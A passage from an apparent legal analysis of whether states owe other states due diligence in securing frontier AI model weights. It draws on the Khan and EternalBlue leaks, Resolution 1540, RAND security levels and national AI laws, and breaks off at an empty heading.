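Lawyers who favour a wider duty can point to its long history outside environmental law. Ridings's *La diligence due en droit international* traces due diligence to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality in war and on the protection of foreigners and their property. International courts later derived it from the idea that states must prevent the use of their territory for activities that infringe other states' rights and interests or cause them damage. Max Huber, the arbitrator in the 1928 *Island of Palmas* dispute between the United States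 and the Netherlands, connected the duty to sovereignty. If fumes and river pollution are only examples of a broader principle, that principle could also cover a dangerous AI model.

According to Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), several states took a similar position during the climate proceedings. They argued that due diligence has an independent normative character, applies beyond environmental harm and does not require the harm to reach a threshold of significance. The Court, however, kept the threshold and described the duty as one to prevent significant harm to the environment.

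Neil McDonald took the opposite view in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), arguing that due diligence exists only where a particular rule requires it. Kenny later argued the same for cyber operations. The history Ridings describes can also support this view, since neutrality and the protection of foreigners each had their own rules. In the lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026), Ridings observed that scholarly opinion has moved in this direction over several decades, from treating due diligence as a primary obligation to treating it as a standard of conduct attached to one.

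In Foster's view, the climate opinion consolidates due diligence as a global regulatory standard. She notes that the Court seemed to use it to measure performance of every obligation of conduct. B must still find an obligation that binds A, because the standard only determines how hard A must try once it has one.

Oyarzábal, an Argentine member of the International Law Commission, suggests treating the no-harm rule, under which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control, as the broad foundation. Prevention would be its environmental version, with the threshold of significant harm and the duty of assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. This arrangement would help B by separating the broad rule from its environmental details, but it would leave B without the most precise parts of the law, because the threshold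 and the duty to assess belong to the environmental version.

B's argument is strongest for physical destruction. It would be strange if A had to protect B's crops from sulphur but could ignore a known danger to B's power stations. But that inconsistency alone does not create a rule of customary law, and the United States and Britain have both declined to accept a general obligation even for cyber operations launched from a state's territory. A tribunal that wanted to find for B might extend the duty of prevention to physical harm by analogy. This would be new law, and the tribunal would have little support for extending the duty to financial loss as well.

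### The International Law Commission's work on due diligence

The International Law Commission began its study of due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) is an introduction. According to the Commission's guide to its work on the topic, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), she reviewed material from the late nineteenth century onwards, set out questions for later study and discussed what form the final product might take.

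The report covers cyberspace as well as environmental, human rights and humanitarian law, and deals only with the obligations of states. Ridings considered it too early to decide whether due diligence belongs to the primary or the secondary rules. Oyarzábal, who describes the report in his statement, agreed with her but noted that most states in the climate proceedings had associated due diligence with primary obligations.

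When the Commission discussed the report in July 2026, several members raised questions that would matter for weights. Oyarzábal warned against using environmental law as a template for every field, although it has the most detailed practice. He wanted legal fields and systems compared first, and recalled that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already struggled to make such a comparison. In *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) had set out to discover whether due diligence means the same thing in different fields. According to Oyarzábal, the association discontinued the study group because it lacked a workable method.

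He also called for closer study of what a state "ought to have known". In his view, the law can hold technologically capable states to a higher standard of knowledge, particularly for shared risks such as those in cyberspace. If the Commission adopted this view, it would help B against a government with advanced intelligence services and a large AI industry. His colleagues Nguyen, Sall and Fathalla stressed differences in states' capacities, while Forteau doubted whether one could clearly separate the diligence of states from that of private companies. Separating them would be especially hard for AI, because the company does nearly all the work of guarding the weights.

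By 1 September, the International Law Commission's list of documents for the year, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), included a draft chapter on due diligence for the annual report but no draft rules on the subject. The General Assembly's Sixth Committee, where government lawyers respond to the Commission, debated the annual report in four meetings from 26 to 28 October 2026. Governments' statements there can be evidence of what they believe the law requires. But a delegation does not accept a duty to guard model weights by welcoming the project or advising caution, and a claimant would need a much clearer statement.

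### A duty drawn from precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues try to establish a duty to regulate AI without relying on the environmental cases alone. They start from the view of many experts that AI might cause human extinction and that nobody can put the risk at zero. They then argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to humanity's existence. They read this principle together with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, and conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI development.

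Their starting point is fairly secure for this purpose. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinion is much weaker evidence than the IPCC's findings, but "plausible indications" of a risk need not amount to scientific proof.

The claim about precaution is harder to accept. In the climate opinion, the Court treated precaution as part of due diligence under the environmental duty and as a guide to the standard of conduct "where applicable". The Court did not describe precaution as an independent source of obligations in every field, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact legal contours. But they may not need so strong a claim. If the right to life already obliges a state to protect people from AI, precaution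 need only affect how much protection the state must provide.

The right to life raises the question of whom A must protect. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty containing this right, requires a state to secure it for individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and B's patients are in B. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took the broader view that states must also address activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. The Committee's views are not binding, and the United States has long rejected such a reading. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it. Even on the Committee's view, A could argue that the impact was indirect because a thief and a buyer came between the developer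 and the patient.

If the threat is human extinction, the territorial problem largely disappears, because people in A are in danger too. B could then argue, as another party to the Covenant, that A was failing to protect them. Under the climate opinion's reasoning about obligations in which all parties have an interest, such a claim could lead to an order to stop the breach but not to reparation for B itself.

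The argument also leaves open what regulation must contain. A's AI law might require testing and reporting but set no security rules for weights. B would reply that such a law controls only the developer, so it has no effect on anyone who steals the model. This is a good reason to treat security as part of any serious regulation. A would answer that governments have chosen otherwise. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, but note that it does not specifically address the danger of extinction.

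B could bring a claim over deaths in its hospitals by arguing that A had evidence that a particular model could help to kill people but did not require the company to guard it. Because this claim does not depend on extinction, it needs less speculation about the future. B would still have to persuade a tribunal that A owed the duty to patients outside its territory.

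## Centrifuge designs and stolen exploits, two earlier leaks that could not be undone

A weight leak is permanent because weights can be copied, unlike the smelter fumes and carbon emissions in the environmental cases. Two earlier leaks also involved information that could be copied. In 1975 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands with designs for machines that enrich uranium. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Both leaks created serious dangers for other countries, yet no state appears to have demanded compensation from the Netherlands or the United States for losing the information. State A would cite this lack of claims against State B, so the reasons for it matter.

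### Khan's three years in the Netherlands

In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium used in power stations and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. The three countries' joint enterprise, Urenco, had a plant in the Dutch town of Almelo. In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner.

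According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited the Almelo plant within a week of starting work. His employers let him visit many times, although he had no official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year the Dutch partner gave him documents on two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

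The Dutch intelligence service began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked for technical information that his own projects did not require. He lost his enrichment work in October 1975 as official concern grew. His colleague Frits Veerman also raised the alarm, and suffered for it. The Dutch Socialist Party (SP) complained in *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) that Veerman had lost his job and that the government had intimidated him.

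Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, explained the inaction differently. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), he claimed that the Dutch did not act against Khan in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities. Laufer also records two American requests not to arrest Khan, but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. If Lubbers was right about 1975, the Dutch deliberately let a suspect go while they could still have stopped him, but the United States would be badly placed to complain.

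After allegations appeared in the press in 1979, the Dutch government set up an internal inquiry and sent a report to parliament in February 1980. *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, says officials had noted in July 1979 that Khan had access to the 4-M, a newer Dutch centrifuge then under development. The published report did not mention it. The ministries released the original *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* by the Bos working group only in December 2005. An injured state that relied on the public report would have underestimated what the Netherlands had lost.

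The prosecution achieved little. In February 1981 the authorities announced a criminal investigation but issued no arrest warrant, because they saw no prospect of extraditing Khan, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*. They also opened preliminary investigations into FDO and another company. Khan was tried over two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, not over the blueprints. In 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not renew the charges. They could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there.

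### Where the designs went

Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had produced enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan ordered more components from his suppliers than Pakistan needed and, from the late 1980s, sold the surplus abroad. Laufer reports that Iran received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. From 1997, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It also ordered parts for another 10,000 of a better type and obtained blueprints for a nuclear weapon.

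The transfers to North Korea are less certain. Laufer describes them as suspected and says they probably began around 1997. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that in February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Those dates do not fit the later deliveries to Libya. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government maintained that he had acted without its knowledge.

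Experts disagree about which design Khan sold. Laufer traces Pakistan's basic model, the P-1, to a German centrifuge called the G-1. Stop Wapenhandel cites the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, which found that the P-1 resembled the Dutch 4-M and quoted an official who saw no connection with the G-1. Khan had access to both designs in the Netherlands, so settling the question would not have helped the Dutch government avoid responsibility. In an AI case, several developers may have lost similar models, and the same uncertainty about origin could defeat B's claim.

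### A treaty breach without a claim for damages

Britain had a stronger legal case against the Netherlands than B would have against A, because a treaty covered the information that Khan took. An annex to the treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), required each country to take all appropriate measures to protect classified material and to meet agreed minimum standards. The three governments' joint committee had to be told "without delay" if secrets that the project had produced were lost or disclosed, or if there was reasonable suspicion of this.

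In December 1979 Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons that nationals of other countries needed the joint committee's express agreement before they could see confidential information (Hansard, 1979). Nobody had sought that agreement for Khan or told the committee when he left for Pakistan. Nobody reported the apparent breach until long afterwards, although the treaty required a report. Britain had asked why and received "no satisfactory explanation".

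Article VI of the treaty was stricter still. The three states undertook "to ensure" that the information would not help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Read literally, this was an obligation of result, and Pakistan's use of the designs would have shown a breach. But a tribunal might have read it less strictly, since in 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal interpreted a similar duty "to ensure" as an obligation of conduct. The duty to report suspicions promptly was simpler, and the Netherlands would have found it very hard to defend a delay of more than three years.

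The treaty also provided a forum for disputes, which went first to the joint committee and then to direct settlement between the governments. If both failed, any party to the dispute could request arbitration, unless another party objected on security grounds. The Netherlands could probably have objected, since the case would have been about secret centrifuges, but Britain does not appear to have requested arbitration.

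Britain protested instead. Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister on 6 December 1979, and he assured her that everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition. According to Hansard (1980), she told Parliament in March 1980 that the Dutch government had said it deeply regretted the affair. Under the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, an expression of regret can be a form of satisfaction, and a responsible state may also have to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. The Netherlands gave Britain something resembling both, although neither government seems to have described the exchange in legal terms.

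One reason for stopping there appears in Hansard. In November 1979 William Whitelaw, the home secretary, said that the government attached importance to continuing the centrifuge collaboration. He was answering a question about whether Britain should review its part in such projects. A claim for damages against a partner would have put the project at risk, and the loss would have been hard to value. Thatcher also declined to set up a joint inquiry with West Germany. The three governments reviewed their security rules and tightened how they applied them.

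India, which had the most to fear from a Pakistani bomb, was not a party to the treaty, so it would have had to rely on general international law. It does not seem to have made any claim against the Netherlands either.

### The NSA's stolen tools

In the second leak, the US government lost its own secrets. The Shadow Brokers first advertised NSA tools in August 2016, and on 14 April 2017 they published a set that included EternalBlue, a program for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. How they obtained the tools is not publicly known. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

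Many organisations had not installed the patch. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry program began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital and other health service trusts, and the health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ran as high as $4 billion. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several of their allies publicly blamed North Korea.

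NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, through an update to widely used accounting software, and soon crippled multinational companies such as the Danish shipping group Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It spread through EternalBlue and other methods, so it also reached some patched computers. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and other governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

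No government appears to have claimed reparation from the United States for either attack, though some people did blame it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, and President Vladimir Putin said that American intelligence services were the original source of WannaCry. The White House answered that whoever had built the ransomware was responsible, and the NSA did not publicly acknowledge losing the tools.

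A claimant could easily have attributed the NSA's conduct to the United States, because the NSA is a state organ. But the claimant would still have had to identify a legal duty, and would have faced the dispute over cyber due diligence. The tools resemble the International Law Commission's example of a weapons stockpile even more closely than model weights do, because the NSA kept them for use.

In *Duties Owed* (2017), Walton proposed another route, arguing that states should be liable for cross-border harm from state-sponsored cyber attacks that are too limited to count as a use of force or unlawful intervention. Liability in her sense requires serious harm and a causal link, but no prior breach. She draws on a definition that includes some intangible damage, which avoids the requirement of physical consequences in the Commission's articles on prevention. But her proposal is directed at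 the state that sponsors an attack, so it fits North Korea and Russia much better than the United States, from which the tool was stolen. Extending it to the United States would require treating the storage of exploits as the harmful activity.

Causation would also have been difficult to prove. North Korea and Russia chose to launch the attacks, and the victims had at least two months to install a patch. Under the 2001 Articles, an injured state's own negligence can reduce what it recovers. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had been using some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, so publication was not the only way those tools reached other hackers.

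### What the failure to claim proves

A would argue that states do not bring claims over leaks because they do not believe the law protects them. But under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, a failure to react over time may be evidence of what states regard as law only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Similarly, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that states' failure to prosecute could support a custom only if they felt legally obliged to abstain.

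The Khan case is poor evidence for A on this test. Britain reacted as soon as it had the facts, and a minister publicly identified a treaty duty that the Netherlands had not performed, so Britain's later decision not to ask for money cannot show that no duty existed. The case is not much help to B either, because Britain relied on a treaty between three partners, and a protest over a breach of that treaty does not establish that states which never agreed to the duty also owe it.

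The apparent lack of legal claims against the United States after WannaCry is harder to interpret. Alliance politics may explain why Britain blamed only North Korea even though its hospitals suffered, since its intelligence services depend heavily on the NSA. But alliance politics cannot explain why Russia, whose computers were also badly affected, does not seem to have turned its accusation into a legal claim, when Putin was willing to embarrass Washington. Russia may have doubted that the United States had breached any duty, and may also have seen that a rule making states pay for lost cyber weapons would apply to its own.

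Secrecy and the lack of a court would have discouraged any claimant. The evidence of how the NSA stored its tools was classified, and the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. A state could still have sent a diplomatic note demanding compensation. But states do not appear to have done so even against North Korea or Russia for these two attacks, although several governments publicly blamed those countries and called the attacks unacceptable. If states do not claim from the attacker, their failure to claim from the state that lost the tool is very weak evidence that it owed them nothing.

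This helps B answer A's argument, but B bears the burden of proving a custom and needs positive evidence for it. Neither leak led a state to pay, or accept that it owed payment, for losing dangerous information, so B can say at most that the question remains open. Future claimants may also be less hesitant. Many governments hold exploits and would fear the precedent, but few have developers of frontier models on their territory, so most states would have more to gain than to lose from a rule on weights.

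### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The Khan affair eventually led to new law through the United Nations Security Council. Khan's network had relied on private intermediaries and weak export controls. In December 2001 one of his associates signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian engineering company for 25,000 centrifuge components. The company later said it had believed the parts were for Dubai's oil and gas industries. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted the ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya with parts for 1,000 centrifuges. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with the conduct of states and included little about businessmen who traded between them.

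President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution on proliferation in September 2003. He repeated the request on 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, in a speech that described the network in detail. The Council, which then included Pakistan, adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April. The resolution does not name Khan, and its supporters were at least as concerned about terrorists acquiring weapons, but his network had shown how much a few private traders could do to spread nuclear technology.

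The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution's main duties bind every member state. States may not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or transferring them. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls to prevent the spread of these weapons and the means to deliver them, including controls over "related materials". A state must:

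- account for such items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- maintain border controls and police work against illicit trafficking;
- control exports and trans-shipment, with penalties for violations.

If these duties had existed in 1975, they would have covered the centrifuge designs. The resolution defines related materials to include technology as well as materials and equipment, and suppliers' lists include enrichment technology. The Netherlands would have had to secure the documents at FDO even if no treaty partner had complained.

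Model weights are much harder to fit into the definition of related materials. Such materials must be covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, and must be usable to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. No treaty mentions weights. The supplier groups' lists do control technology, which usually means specific information needed to make or use a listed item. B could argue that a model able to explain how to produce a listed pathogen contains such information. But the weights store it, if at all, among much harmless knowledge, and the lists generally exempt information in the public domain, where most of a model's training data comes from.

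The reference to national control lists offers a better route. If A listed certain weights because they could help someone develop biological weapons, the resolution would arguably require A to secure them as well as control their export. The United States came close to this in January 2025, when the Commerce Department put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on its export control list. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A state can largely decide for itself whether this route applies, since the resolution only calls on states to develop such lists where necessary. B might reply that the text does not specify whose list counts, but the Council probably did not mean to let one country's list create binding duties for every other country.

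The broadest reading relies on the opening words of paragraph 3, which require states to establish controls against proliferation, *including* controls over related materials. "Including" suggests that other controls may be necessary too. If A had evidence that a model gave substantial help with biological weapons, B could argue that securing it was one of those other controls. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves A wide discretion over which measures are appropriate. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council only encouraged states to control intangible transfers of technology and information usable for these weapons, which would be odd if the earlier resolution had already made all such controls compulsory.

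Even on the broadest reading, Resolution 1540 covers only help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery, so it would not apply to an attack on B's hospital computers. Its duty to "account for" items would also work badly for weights. A developer whose weights have been copied still has every file, so checking the stock would not reveal the theft as it would with uranium.

### Use, alteration and repair

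The leaks also differ in how quickly others could use the material. Khan needed a factory, trained staff and foreign components to turn the blueprints into enriched uranium, and it took him more than two years. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) notes that the Dutch report mentioned the export of 6,500 special tubes. Using EternalBlue required little more than an ordinary computer, and WannaCry appeared four weeks after the exploit's publication. A frontier model falls between the two because it needs costly hardware, but people with little training can then get instructions for using it from the model itself.

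An early warning is more valuable when the thief still needs equipment to use what was stolen. In November 1978, Britain introduced export controls on certain inverters, which regulate the electricity supplied to centrifuge motors. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who pressed ministers about Khan, suggested that Britain could have acted much earlier if the Dutch had told it what they knew. A prompt warning about stolen weights could help other states watch for suspicious purchases of AI chips or computing time. It would help less if the thief already had a data centre, as a foreign government might.

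A thief can also improve on stolen information. Pakistan moved from the P-1 to the P-2, which spun twice as fast, and in 1987 Khan's laboratory began publishing technical papers on its advances. Programmers built EternalBlue into new malicious programs, but it still relied on the same flaw in Windows. Weights can be improved as the centrifuge designs were, though this takes further training rather than a new factory. Over time, a claimant would find it harder to show how much of the harm came from the leaked model and how much from later work on it.

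Defenders had the best chance against EternalBlue, because one company could repair the flaw for everyone who installed its update. No update could counter the leaked centrifuge designs, but governments could restrict the supply of parts and inspect places where centrifuges might be running. A leaked model has no single flaw to repair. If it is good at finding weaknesses in software, each repair removes one target, but the thief can still use the model to search for others. A developer can help by giving trusted organisations the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but that advantage ends once the thief also has a copy. The NSA knew it had to warn Microsoft, whereas if A learned that such a model had leaked, it might not know which company to warn or what to tell it to fix.

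## The standard of care a state could be held to

No tribunal examined how carefully the Netherlands had guarded the centrifuge designs or the United States its hacking tools. A due diligence claim over a weight leak would depend on how careful the state had been. Suppose that a developer in State A loses the weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. A's law regulates models with that ability, so these are covered weights. A few months later, criminals use a copy to lock hospital records in State B and empty accounts at its banks. Whether A owed B any duty to prevent this is unsettled, especially for the banks, but assume that a tribunal has found one and must now decide what a careful government would have done.

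### What makes the standard stricter or looser

The 2025 climate opinion confirmed that the required care rises with the risk and can change as knowledge improves. The abstract of *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on responsibility for AI infrastructure, lists the main variables: how severe and likely the harm is, what the state knows, how much control it has and what means are reasonably available to it. A tribunal would have to weigh these for the particular model and year.

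A would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the misuse, since it regulated the model because of its capabilities. A government may also have warned likely victims in its own country. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly held emergency briefings with executives of major Wall Street banks in the spring of 2026 about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If A had similarly briefed its own banks, it could hardly claim that the danger to B's banks was unforeseeable.

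Danger to patients justifies more care than losses at the banks. In judging the gravity of the harm, State A has to consider what later holders of the weights might do as well as the first attack, because it cannot get the copies back. An outdated model such as Miqu would need much less care.

More capable states owe more care, but the International Law Commission expects every government to show some vigilance and to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. The standard also depends on how much control the state has over the firm. In the 2007 Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice measured a state's duty to prevent genocide partly by its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. By analogy, state A owes considerable care if the developer's headquarters, staff and servers are all in A. If a foreign developer only rents a data centre there, A can inspect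 the building but cannot easily vet engineers who log in from abroad.

### What security is available

RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each level should stop. Most people in the field now use this scale.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
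| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
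| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND cautioned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a tribunal should not read them as a code. The lists are still useful because they match precautions to attackers.

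It is hard to say which level developers reach because most of the evidence consists of promises and estimates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and identifies weight security as a common component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

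Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered theft by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes. It left protection against theft by state-level attackers to a later standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is one writer's judgment rather than an audit. Practice may also lag behind policy. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of an industry security project said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which would fall short even of SL2.

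SL5 still seems unachievable. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was "currently not possible", and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called protection against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices do not reach SL5 and probably will not before AI can automate AI research.

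The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the developers, hopes to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The design keeps weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from extracting the weights even if the other defences failed. The buildings and chips this requires take years to develop, so a firm could not add them after learning that an attack was likely.

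Only a government can provide some of what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private staff vetting is enough and suggest that firms may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that companies will need help from their state's security agencies at the highest security levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort, and Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company can pay for guards and encryption but cannot check a job applicant against secret files, so if A has such files and never uses them, the failure is A's.

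A tribunal could reasonably expect A to require SL3 for the model in the scenario, because threats from criminals and insiders are foreseeable and measures against them exist. SL4 is more debatable, because experts disagree about its benefits and some of its technology was immature in 2024. A tribunal could not fairly expect SL5 in 2026, but it could ask whether A had begun the measures that take years to implement.

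### What states already require

The European Union has the broadest binding rule. Article 55(1)(d) of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, but the Act does not specify what level is adequate.

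A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to SL3. Developers must also keep a register of where the weights are, encrypt them and screen staff. A developer that learns its weights have been extracted must report this to the EU's AI Office within five days. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

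Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, though they doubt that governments have the expertise to enforce it well. This could help B even if A is outside the EU, because A could not easily call a precaution unaffordable if its developer already had to take it to sell in the EU. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a developer has never put on the market, which may include the most dangerous ones.

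California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. In the scenario, the theft would not be reportable, even with the bank losses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

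Illinois comes closer to a direct security duty. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, a statute taking effect on the same day requires large developers to adopt safeguards to protect weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

The federal government has no comparable rule for private developers. Its one general control on weights, the export rule of January 2025, never operated in practice. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the new rule in a notice about remote access to chips and servers (BIS, 2026).

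The US government has acted against a single firm. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, even to the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department ended the directive after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The directive restricted who could use the models and is not known to have set any standard for storing them. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

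China does not appear to have a rule specifically requiring developers to secure model weights. Its cybersecurity and data security laws impose general duties to protect networks and important data. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 framework lists theft of model parameters as a risk, but the framework is only guidance. Secrecy also matters less where developers publish the weights of their best models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced models whose weights anyone can download.

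### National rules as evidence

B would have a weak argument if it claimed that these laws show a customary duty to secure weights. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, notes that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris*, although the reasons governments give for it may come to count as such. The reasons he collects mostly concern a state's right to protect its own AI assets. In the Pax Silica declaration, for example, 24 signatories undertook to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Such statements would support a complaint by A against a thief, but they contain no acknowledgement that A owes care to B.

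The laws are better evidence of what care involves once a tribunal has accepted that a duty exists. The 2025 climate opinion allows even non-binding standards to inform due diligence, so B would not have to prove that each measure was customary law. But the laws share little beyond a security plan that covers insiders and outsiders and some reporting of serious incidents. None prescribes a RAND level or clearly requires protection against a determined foreign intelligence service. A tribunal could treat the common elements as a minimum for states with frontier developers, but it would have to base any stricter standard on the gravity of the risk.

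A's own laws would also be evidence. If A required SL3 but never inspected anyone, B could argue that A itself considered SL3 practicable. A would not necessarily be responsible for falling short of its own strict rules, because the International Court of Justice held in the *ELSI* case of 1989 that a breach of national law is not automatically a breach of international law. A also could not avoid responsibility by blaming a province, since the 2001 Articles on state responsibility treat the conduct of regional authorities as the state's own.

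### Theft by a foreign intelligence service

In one version of the scenario, State C's intelligence service steals the weights and one of its contractors later sells a copy to the criminals. Before the theft, State A should have required SL3, told the developer what its agencies knew about State C's plans and helped to vet the people with access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. A warning can therefore be more useful than another security rule, and its only significant drawback for State A is some risk to its sources.

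While the theft is under way, A's duty depends on what it can detect. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a failure to notice one does not prove that A was careless. If A's agencies do notice the theft, they should alert the company at once and help it cut the connection. A limit on outgoing data could give them weeks instead of hours to do so.

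Afterwards A should establish whether C obtained a complete copy, warn other states and press C not to let it spread. A's legal position against C is uncertain because states disagree about when a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty. According to Kurosaki, France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to a country's systems as a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions, and copying weights usually causes none of these. Britain does not accept a sovereignty rule for cyber operations at all, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

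This is the hardest version of the case for B, because A could have done everything reasonable and still lost the weights. B's best evidence would be a warning that A's agencies received but never passed on.

### An employee who sells a copy

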